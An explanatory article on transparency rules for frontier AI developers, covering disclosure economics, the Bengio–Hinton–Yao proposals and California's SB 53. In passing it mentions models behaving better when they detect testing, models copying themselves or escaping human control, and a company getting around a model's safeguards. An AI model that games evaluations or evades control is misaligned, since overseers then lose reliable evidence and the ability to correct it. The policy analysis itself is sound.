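# Transparency rules for frontier AI developers: incident reporting, registration and third-party audits

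## Why outsiders depend on developers' own safety reports

Transparency rules for frontier AI developers are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to tell a government, the public or both what those models can do, how the companies limit the danger and what has gone wrong. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, able to write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, legislators usually use a proxy, the amount of computation used to train the model. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies, for example 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

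These laws try to correct an information asymmetry, in which developers know much more about a risk than the people exposed to it or the officials responsible for regulating it. Developers have the models, the test results and most of the staff who can interpret them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the research organisation GovAI on how California should implement its disclosure law, is based on the same observation. Because frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and empowers public bodies to check their claims.

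Legislators have three main remedies. Incident reporting requires developers to tell an authority about specified failures or harms within a fixed time. Registration requires them to give an authority specified facts about themselves or their models, so that the authority knows who is building what. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines whether a developer meets stated criteria and issues a formal finding. This distinguishes an audit from an outside review, which an independent body conducts at the developer's invitation and on terms the developer agrees to. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and their co-authors proposed all three remedies in 2023.

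### How a developer tests a model

A developer starts by listing the harms it fears, usually help with biological or chemical weapons, break-ins to computer systems, and actions by the model against the wishes of the people running it. Nobody can test the harms themselves, so the staff choose substitute tests for each one. For biology, they may use expert-written questions about laboratory procedure, or a trial in which novices attempt part of a laboratory task, half with the model's help and half without. For hacking, they put the model in a closed network and count how many planted weaknesses it exploits.

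The staff then try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, letting it try many times, and often undoing the training or turning off the filters that make it refuse. They compare the result with a limit the company set beforehand and decide what protections a release would need. The company publishes a transparency report with the new model, which describes the model and summarises the risk assessments. Developers often call this report a system card or model card.

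The developer's summary of its safety testing is most of what an outsider gets, and many important decisions, such as which tests to run, were made before it was written. A low score on a set of biology questions may mean that the model is harmless, or that the questions had little to do with making a weapon. Readers can dispute a test the report describes, but they cannot see a harder test that the company considered and dropped.

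The effort behind a test matters just as much. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network on 5% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. A team that lets it try once has a 95% chance of recording a failure. A team that lets it try fifty times has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of seeing at least one success. Both teams could truthfully report what they saw, but a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts, the tools or the hours of expert work can't tell whether a failure was due to a weak model or too little testing.

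Developers can also omit results without writing anything false, for example by running twelve tests and describing only the nine reassuring ones. Some models have no report at all because the company uses them only internally, to write code or do research. This can go on for weeks or months before a release, and some of these models are never released. Such a model can still leak, be stolen or misbehave on the company's own systems, and people outside may not know it exists.

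### How much developers disclose

Academic researchers have repeatedly measured the gap since 2023. The newest edition of their work, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators ("foundation model" is the wider term for general-purpose models, frontier or not). Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computation; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risk tests and safeguards; and 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and whether the company discloses security and misuse incidents. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices, and seven did. They compiled the public information themselves for six more, including Anthropic and xAI.

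The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable because the researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and, according to the project page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the standard for several others. Some of the drop does reflect reduced disclosure. Wan and colleagues cite AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, though it was still one of the top three scorers. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

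Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, the highest in the index's history. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, xAI and Midjourney share no information about the risks of their models or the steps they take against them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the scored members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, were all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

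Companies tend to publish that they tested their models for risks, along with some scores, but they say much less about their methods. They seldom give enough detail for anyone to repeat the safety tests, and only some give outside evaluators access before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had memorized the answers. The indicators on risk testing measure what a developer publishes when it releases a model, so they do not cover models kept inside the company.

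In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale AI risk, published more recent figures in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of experts graded nine companies in several domains. In information sharing, which has ten indicators, one company got a B+, two got a B−, and the other six got D+ or worse. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 out of 4.3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index also found that the largest companies had "weakened key safety commitments".

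Neither index can show whether a published claim is right. In the transparency index, a developer earns a point for disclosing a risk evaluation even if the evaluation is poor. The scores are therefore best read as an upper limit on what outsiders know.

### The market for lemons

In a standard economic model of trade, one side knows the quality of the goods and the other does not. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) built this model around used cars, using the American slang for a bad one. Owners know whether their car is good, but buyers know only the average quality, so all cars sell at one price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars still for sale then falls, buyers lower their offers, and more of the better cars leave the market.

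Akerlof's numerical version shows that this can stop trade entirely. Suppose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. With full information, every car could be sold, because each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price p, only owners with x below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which buyers value at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, so they will not pay p. This holds at every price, and no car is sold.

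The market for AI has not collapsed in this way. Customers can judge most of what they pay for, such as how well a model writes code, by using it. Safety is the quality hidden from them, and Akerlof's point about the incentive to supply quality still applies to it. He wrote that when buyers judge by an average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the one who provided it.

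Three hypothetical developers have models with different chances of causing a serious accident in a year: 1% for developer A, 5% for B and 20% for C. Outsiders know these figures but not which belongs to whom, so they have to treat each developer as average, at (1 + 5 + 20)/3, or about 8.7%. A looks nearly nine times as dangerous as it is, and C less than half as dangerous. If C spends heavily and cuts its risk from 20% to 17%, the average falls by one point. Outsiders then credit C with only one point of its three-point improvement, and they credit A and B with the same one point without either spending anything.

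Akerlof also listed institutions that arise to counter the problem, but they fit AI badly. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but no company could compensate for the damage from a man-made epidemic. A brand name lets customers retaliate after a bad experience, which works for hamburgers but not for a one-time accident. He also mentioned licensing, which involves the state.

### The unravelling argument

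Opponents of disclosure laws can use an optimistic reply to Akerlof. If good sellers lose by being taken for average ones, they have every reason to prove that they are good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out the consequences. Economists call the result "unravelling", because the best sellers leave the silent group first, then the next best, and so on.

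Suppose each of the three developers can prove its true risk without spending money or effort, and each wants outsiders to think its risk is as low as possible.

| Step | Still silent | Risk outsiders assign to a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 8.7% | A, by 7.7 points (B too, by 3.7) |
| 2 | B, C | 12.5% | B, by 7.5 points |
| 3 | C | 20% | nobody |

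A publishes first because it has the most to gain. That makes silence look worse, because the average for the two remaining developers is (5 + 20)/2, or 12.5%. B, which already had a modest reason to publish, now has a strong one. Once B has published, everyone can work out that the silent developer is the one at 20%. Whether C then publishes makes no difference to what people believe.

Autor's lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004) describe the market for lemons and unravelling as rough inverses. In the market for lemons, bad products lower the price of good ones, while under unravelling, good products lower the price of bad ones. Which happens depends on whether sellers have a credible way to disclose and how much it costs. If unravelling worked in AI, a law compelling disclosure would be a needless expense.

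### Four conditions, and why they are weak here

Real markets seldom unravel to the point where every firm discloses. In their review of the economic literature, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight assumptions behind the unraveling result and call them "often strong". For frontier AI, four conditions matter most: outsiders can check a claim, disclosure costs the firm little, the audience punishes silence, and the firm knows its own risk.

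The 1981 models assume that a seller may keep quiet but cannot lie. The example depends on that assumption: if C can also announce 1%, outsiders learn nothing from A's announcement and again assume 8.7% for every developer. Laws against false advertising deter invented figures but do little about a true figure from a weak test. Nor can anyone measure a model's "1% chance of a serious accident" directly, the way an inspector measures the temperature of a restaurant's fridge.

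If a developer hires someone to vouch for it, outsiders must trust the person hired. Dranove and Jin point to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the company issuing a bond chose and paid the rating agency. In theoretical work they cite, sellers who can shop among several certifiers and publish only the best result produce a biased picture even if every rating is honest. They also describe American garages that pass cars that should fail their smog tests, because a reputation for easy passes brings in business. Some motor vehicle departments respond by anonymously sending in cars to check the garages.

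Disclosure also has drawbacks for whoever discloses. In Autor's example, an appraisal costs $5,000, so owners who value their paintings at less than $10,000 don't have them appraised, and those paintings never sell. If publishing did each of the three developers as much harm as losing eight points of reputation, none would be the first to publish. A would gain only 7.7 points by doing so, so it would stay silent, and so would the others. The staff time needed to write up tests is probably the smallest drawback. A detailed account can show competitors how a company trains its models, show criminals where its safeguards are weak, and give lawyers material after an accident.

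Dranove and Jin survey research that suggests two more reasons for sellers not to disclose. A seller with good results today may hesitate to publish them because people will expect the same next year, when the results may be worse. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. This is how Dranove and Jin explain why no cigarette maker, even one with a less harmful product, wanted to discuss long-term harm. Similarly, Developer A may prefer that customers not think about accident rates at all.

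Even if disclosure were easy and every claim verifiable, outsiders would still have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and people are bad at this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. A sender sees a number and either reveals it truthfully or withholds it, and a receiver then guesses the number. Senders earn more when the guess is high and receivers when it is accurate, so in theory senders should withhold only the lowest possible number. In fact, senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough. An article on the economics site VoxEU about an earlier version of the experiments adds that guesses improved when the researchers told receivers how often senders with each number had disclosed it. A laboratory game with small stakes differs from a government buying AI, but if outsiders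 make the same mistake and treat silence as a sign of average risk, 8.7%, A and B still disclose and outsiders underestimate C's risk by more than half.

The transparency index offers some evidence that developers disclose more when their audience is attentive. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored far higher than those that sell to consumers or to both. Stanford CRFM reports that they earned about five times as many points for disclosing what goes into a model. Business buyers ask questions and can take their contracts elsewhere. This evidence is only tentative, because the sample included just four companies that sell mainly to businesses.

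Even well-informed customers would not be enough, because much of the harm would fall on other people. If a model helps someone spread a disease or shut down a hospital's computers, most of the victims will never have paid the developer anything, so they have no purchase to withhold. Customers who look after their own interests will count only their own share of the danger. If that share is a hundredth, A's reward for proving itself safe shrinks from 7.7 points to less than a tenth of a point, and almost any drawback to disclosure would outweigh it. This seems the most serious of the audience's failures, since educating consumers would not fix it.

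The remaining condition is that the firm knows its own risk. AI developers know less about their risk than car owners, who learn about their cars by driving them. Developers rely on stand-in tests, some of which may be badly designed, and a model may behave better during a test than afterwards if there are signs that it is being tested. Nobody has seen enough serious accidents to calculate a rate, so a developer's figure of "1%" is an opinion.

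This ignorance matters for unravelling as well as for safety. *Certification Design with Common Values* describes Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers do not know their own quality, those who know theirs is low can stay silent and be mistaken for the ignorant. Add a developer D that has done no testing and has nothing to disclose, and suppose outsiders put its risk at the average of the other three, 8.7%. A and B still disclose, but C and D stay silent. Outsiders cannot tell C from D, so they put the risk of each at (20 + 8.7)/2, or about 14%, which makes silence better for C than disclosing its true risk of 20%.

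### What each remedy repairs

The legal remedies roughly match the first three of these conditions. A third-party audit makes a developer's claims checkable only to the extent that the auditor sees the model and the unpublished results, and does not depend on the developer for its next contract. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks.

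Incident reporting rules can't remove the drawbacks of disclosure for developers, but a deadline backed by a penalty makes staying silent worse than reporting, and a confidential report to an authority reveals less than a public one. Incident reports also provide a rough check on earlier claims. If a developer advertised a 1% risk and then reports three serious accidents, its estimate will look doubtful.

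Outsiders can't hold a developer's silence against it unless they know it has a model to report on. Registration gives them this information, including for internal models if the law covers them. It also involves officials, who can act on behalf of people who aren't customers and, unlike bystanders, can fine the developer.

One objection to such mandates comes from the same body of theory. If sellers keep quiet only because disclosure is costly, forcing them all to disclose makes society spend more on disclosure than the information is worth, a result Dranove and Jin credit to Jovanovic. That may well be right for paintings, but it assumes that the people who gain from the information are the buyers and sellers. The objection is much weaker when an accident would harm someone else.

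None of the three remedies directly shows a developer how much risk it poses. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but has to work with the same evaluations, and the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. Incident reports will slowly add up to something like an accident rate, but only for the kinds of accident that happen often. A register records that a model exists and perhaps how much computation went into it, and neither is a good measure of how dangerous the model is.

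A duty to disclose can make this problem worse. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work from the 1980s and 1990s in which a firm that must publish whatever it finds investigates less. Their example is a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose them all. An AI developer under the same rule could let its model try the practice network once instead of fifty times, and report the failure in full. Rules about publishing results therefore need to come with a rule about how much testing the developer must do.

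## What Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors proposed

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, appeared on 24 October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety met in Britain. In it, they set out rules they thought governments should impose on the most capable AI systems. The paper has fewer than four pages of text, and the proposals on transparency take up two sentences. They wanted regulators to require model registration, whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. They also wanted regulators to have access to advanced systems before release to test them for dangerous capabilities.

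Seven months later, just before a second summit in Seoul, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) published a longer, revised version of the proposals in *Science*, titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The biggest change to the transparency rules concerned audits. The 2023 proposals had left the examination of models to regulators, but the new version called for external auditors inside the companies from the start of a model's development.

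### Who signed, and what "consensus" meant

Twenty-four people signed the first version, and the computer scientist Trevor Darrell joined them for the second. Bengio, Hinton and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Authors from other fields included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, who died before the *Science* version came out. Four of the authors worked at Chinese universities. According to a University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, this was the first time such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for governments.

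One of the authors commented under an online copy of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that industry had taken no part. That is a fair description of the companies, but several signatories had commercial ties. In the *Science* version, Jeff Clune disclosed that he advised Google DeepMind, and Hadfield disclosed that she had advised OpenAI until 2023. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and others had co-founded AI companies.

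Bengio and colleagues called their work a "short consensus paper", yet in the same abstract they acknowledged a "lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The consensus was therefore among the signatories and a circle of like-minded specialists. TIME reported that the 2023 recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts.

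A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), suggests broad support for the transparency measures in particular. Depending on the kind of risk, 62% to 87% of experts agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it. The range was 70% to 91% for sharing information about incidents and security threats, and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protections. Nearly all the experts thought each measure technically feasible, though that is a lower bar than political or commercial feasibility.

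### What each proposal was for

The authors hardly explained their transparency proposals. Most of the reasoning is in works they cited, some of which they had helped to write.

Hadfield had already argued for registration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They wrote that the public could not see who might be responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI, and that the government should start by collecting basic information. In 2024 Bengio and his co-authors went further. They wanted developers to register key information about frontier systems and their data sets throughout the life cycle, so a developer would have to update its entry when it retrained the model or put it to a new use. Data sets give officials an early hint of what a model may be able to do. For example, a model trained on thousands of laboratory protocols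 may have learned laboratory methods, even if no one has tested it yet.

Hadfield also co-wrote the paper cited for the reporting duties, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The paper called for reports that would alert people to new risks, push developers towards safer practices and show policymakers where rules were needed. Voluntary collections of incidents already existed, and the best known, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 reports. But it covered tangible harms from released systems and left out near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. This is a large omission for the worst risks, because the aim is to learn about them before the harm happens. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses, defining incidents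 as events that "did or could have caused harm".

Kolt and colleagues also tried to make reporting less harmful to the developer. Details of how a developer builds its models would go only to government. Reports of risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own. An incident report would describe the dangerous use without revealing the model's design or training data. Competitors could receive it without the developer's name, although they might guess the name from the tests described.

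Whistleblower protections are for cases in which a company's report leaves something out, such as tests that employees may know about but few other people do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists these protections as one of four ways to check developers' claims, along with human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, and hardware that can verify how a company used it.

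Neither version explains how governments would monitor supercomputers. The likely reason to monitor them is that a frontier model needs a very large machine, which is harder to hide than a model. An official who knows which companies are running very large training jobs can check those jobs against the register and ask about any that are missing. This would also reveal unregistered models that a company keeps for its own use.

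Access to a model before release lets regulators run their own tests instead of reading about the developer's tests. In 2023 the authors wanted regulators to test whether a model could copy itself without human help, break into computer systems, or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. In 2024 they added large-scale persuasion and weapons development to the list.

### Auditors from the start of development

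Governments began to write reporting rules between the two versions. President Biden issued an executive order days after the first appeared. As Kolt and colleagues describe it, the order required developers to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who held the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of adversarial tests. It initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on genetic sequences. It did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain.

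Bengio and colleagues cited the order and the European Union's AI Act when they objected to rules that required only reports of "voluntary or underspecified model evaluations shortly before deployment". A developer can comply with such rules without telling officials much. If testing is voluntary, a company that skips a test has no result to report. If the test is underspecified, one attempt at a practice network counts as much as fifty. A bad result is least welcome shortly before release, because the company has already spent its money and may have announced a date. A model that the company never releases may escape the rule altogether.

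Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors proposed requiring developers to give external auditors on-site, "white-box" and fine-tuning access from the start of development. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's internal parameters and workings, and fine-tuning access lets them train it further. They cited *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which argues that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers are likely to miss rare failures and dormant capabilities. This is the most intrusive of the transparency proposals, because it gives outsiders access to a company's most valuable property. Working on the company's premises partly addresses this, since auditors can study a model without taking a copy away.

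### Why the authors wanted more than insight

Even if all of this worked, and everyone knew that developer C's model had a 20% chance of causing a serious accident within a year, C could still release it. Most of the possible victims are not its customers, and its rivals are close behind. In 2023 Bengio and colleagues compared AI companies to manufacturers that cut costs by dumping waste in rivers and leaving society to deal with it. Measuring the waste helps the people downstream, but the factory has no reason to stop unless someone can make it pay for the damage or shut it down.

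Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors also doubted that outsiders would get as clear a figure as 20%. In 2024 they wrote that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but "cannot reliably rule them out". A model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting, or after someone has given it better tools. More advanced models might also behave differently because they are being evaluated. Disclosing weak evidence in full does not make it stronger, and a regulator still has to decide what to do about the model while the evidence is weak.

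Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within stated limits. If the law instead treats a system as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, every gap in the evidence favors release. Companies already make safety cases in aviation, medical devices and defense software. An AI developer would identify the hazards, describe its safeguards, show that the system would not cross certain red lines and model what might happen if things went wrong. Its claims would have to be falsifiable, meaning specific enough for evidence to prove them wrong.

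Whether a model is released can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator will accept a model only if it breaks into a certain kind of network on fewer than 1% of its attempts. The developer tests it with fifty independent attempts, and all of them fail. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would produce the same result about 61% of the time (0.99^50). If the regulator has to prove danger, the release goes ahead, because fifty failures are no evidence of danger. A developer that has to prove safety needs about 300 failures in a row, enough that a model at the 1% limit would have only a 5% chance of passing by luck. Even then, the result covers only one kind of network and one set of tools, so the developer must explain in its safety case why it should hold elsewhere.

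Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors supported this arrangement by arguing that developers know their own systems best and that governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise quickly. The arrangement should also suit people who disagree about how fast AI will progress, because a developer can more easily show that a system is safe when the system can't do much.

Governments would still need expertise of their own. Bengio and colleagues expected them to set the limits on risk, employ experts and third-party auditors to assess safety cases, and run their own tests. A regulator that can't evaluate a model will also struggle to find the flaw in a long argument by the people who built it. In 2024, as the University of Oxford pointed out, the US AI Safety Institute had a yearly budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. By 2026 the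 institute's successor had $15 million, which the American think tank Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, considers too little for reliable and systematic testing.

### Liability, triggers and the power to stop

Both versions include liability for harms that a developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The 2024 version extends this to harms that foreseeably arise from "deploying powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot predict". A company could not then defend itself by saying that nobody knew what its model would do, because it would be at fault for releasing such a model. The rule would also weaken developers' incentive to test less when they must publish the results, since ignorance would no longer protect them in court.

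Liability can also discourage reporting, since an honest incident report may become evidence in a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues suggested legal safe harbors to protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. It would be difficult to draft a safe harbor that protects companies for reporting an accident without also shielding them from liability for the accident itself.

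Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors wanted stricter requirements to depend on what AI could do. In 2023 they proposed safety standards that varied with a model's capabilities. In 2024 they called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Legislatures that disagree about whether dangerous systems are two or twenty years away could pass the same law, because it would have little effect until the systems arrived. In the meantime, they wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if they found specific dangerous capabilities in their models.

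For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control, both versions call on governments to be prepared to license development, restrict access and require security that could withstand hackers working for a state. The 2023 version also calls on them to be ready to pause development in response to worrying capabilities. The *Science* version adds halting deployment and limiting what AI systems may do on their own in key social roles. Governments would hold these powers in reserve until adequate protections were ready, and neither version calls for an immediate halt.

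The United States later improvised something similar when, in June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, which also describes the order. Third Way objects that the order was not based on a systematic evaluation. The government acted on a tip from another company, which had found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials who had not been involved in earlier safety tests. A government can therefore stop a model without a licensing law, but Bengio and his co-authors had wanted governments to build the capacity to do this beforehand, with standards that developers could read in advance.

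### Objections

Some developers and commentators warned in 2023 that licensing would favor large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a license. Russell called the related claim that big companies wanted regulation to shut out small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He said sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants open every year.

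Bengio's reply is good for the first few years of a licensing rule but weaker after that. According to estimates in the *Science* version, AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. If both trends hold, the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 3.5-fold a year, and a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $23 million in three years. By then, a license tied to a dangerous capability would apply to much smaller companies. Governments could raise the licensing threshold as frontier models improve, but a model that can help make a pathogen would remain just as dangerous when it became cheaper to train.

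The doubts that Bengio and his co-authors raise about testing also apply to capability triggers. If tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, a model may pass the milestone without triggering the rule. Kolt and colleagues noted that a capability threshold may also be harder to define than a fixed number of days before release. As an alternative, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law would not depend on test results and could easily include models that a company keeps to itself. It could also miss a small company with a dangerous model, which falling costs make more likely.

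Others accept that binding rules may be necessary but want transparency first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that disclosure laws will produce the evidence legislators need to write stricter ones, and that overly prescriptive rules may turn into "safety theater". According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, this is dangerously slow if powerful AI is one or two years away, as he estimates. The automatic triggers proposed in 2024 were meant for this situation. Legislators would pass strict rules early, and the rules would take effect when AI reached certain milestones. But legislators would have to define those milestones before they had the evidence that Amodei wants to wait for. If his estimate is roughly right, a badly drawn trigger that legislators can amend seems a smaller risk than having no binding rule.

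Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that all of this focuses too much on the developer. They consider AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited by how fast people and organizations change. They favor a broad set of defenses and call societal resilience the most neglected of them. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by repairing vulnerable software quickly or detecting an outbreak early. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections beyond making models well behaved or keeping them from people who would misuse them. If they are right about availability, even perfect oversight of a few companies only gains time, though they grant that this can be valuable.

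Bengio and colleagues listed resilience among their research priorities, because some people will inevitably misuse AI, and called for tools to detect and defend against cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns. But they expected AI eventually to get around human-built defenses, and thought AI-based defenses would first require safe AI. The disagreement is therefore about how long ordinary defenses can keep up with AI, and nobody has good evidence on that for systems more capable than today's.

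It affects the case for licensing and halting much more than the case for transparency. A hospital or a software maintainer can prepare better if it knows what the newest models can do. Kapoor et al. (2025) supported both developer transparency and independent auditing in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, an essay that brought together people who expect superintelligence soon and people who doubt it.

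### A checklist of the transparency proposals

The two versions together contain seven transparency proposals. The first five date from 2023, and the 2024 version broadened the one on registration and added the last two. The list omits safety cases, liability, licensing and the power to halt because they govern what a developer may do once others know about the risk.

1. Developers register key information about their frontier models and data sets with an authority, and keep it up to date throughout each model's life cycle.
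2. Developers report incidents to an authority. On Kolt and colleagues' account of the duty, this includes near misses.
3. The law protects employees who disclose safety problems.
4. The government monitors the development of frontier models and the use of supercomputers.
5. Regulators have access to advanced models before release and can test them for dangerous capabilities.
6. External auditors have on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of a model's development.
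7. The law requires developers to carry out specified tests, and does not settle for reports of whatever tests they chose to run shortly before release.

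## California's disclosure law of 2025

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically about the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law includes incident reporting and whistleblower protection, two of the seven transparency proposals that Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors made. Its main requirement, that every large developer publish a safety plan and follow it, is closer to the "if-then" commitments they wanted from companies.

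### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, came much closer to the 2023 proposals. The legislature passed it in 2024. It would have applied to models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to a summary by California Assembly staff, developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire a third-party auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether their customers meant to train such a model.

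Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

He then commissioned a report from a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had proposed a national registry of AI models with two co-authors in 2023. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out that June and introduced the "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own precautions and outsiders can check the evidence. The working group recommended public risk assessments, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It cited the tobacco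 companies, which had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

SB 53 originally had a verification requirement of its own, independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators took it out in early September 2025, days before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists this among more than a dozen changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators also:

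- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- made risk assessments of internally used models confidential;
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

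*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

### Which developers the law covers

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a general-purpose model intending to use that much computation.

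Engineers estimate training computation as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

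6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is 4% below the threshold, so the law would not cover the model if training stopped there. But the total also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications by the developer. The law applies if these add more than about 4.2%. If they add 10%, for example, the total is 1.056 × 10^26.

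The calculation is harder for recent models, many of which use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion at a time, the formula would give 9.6 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold, though the model might still be very capable. Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation differently, because the model must generate many practice answers to learn from. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, so slightly more than five trillion tokens of practice answers would put the original model over the threshold. The statute counts reinforcement learning but does not specify whether that includes generating the answers.

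Outsiders usually can't calculate a model's training compute because they don't know how many parameters it has or how many tokens it was trained on. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish either figure, or to register. In practice, a company decides for itself whether the law covers it, and the state finds out when the company publishes something. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

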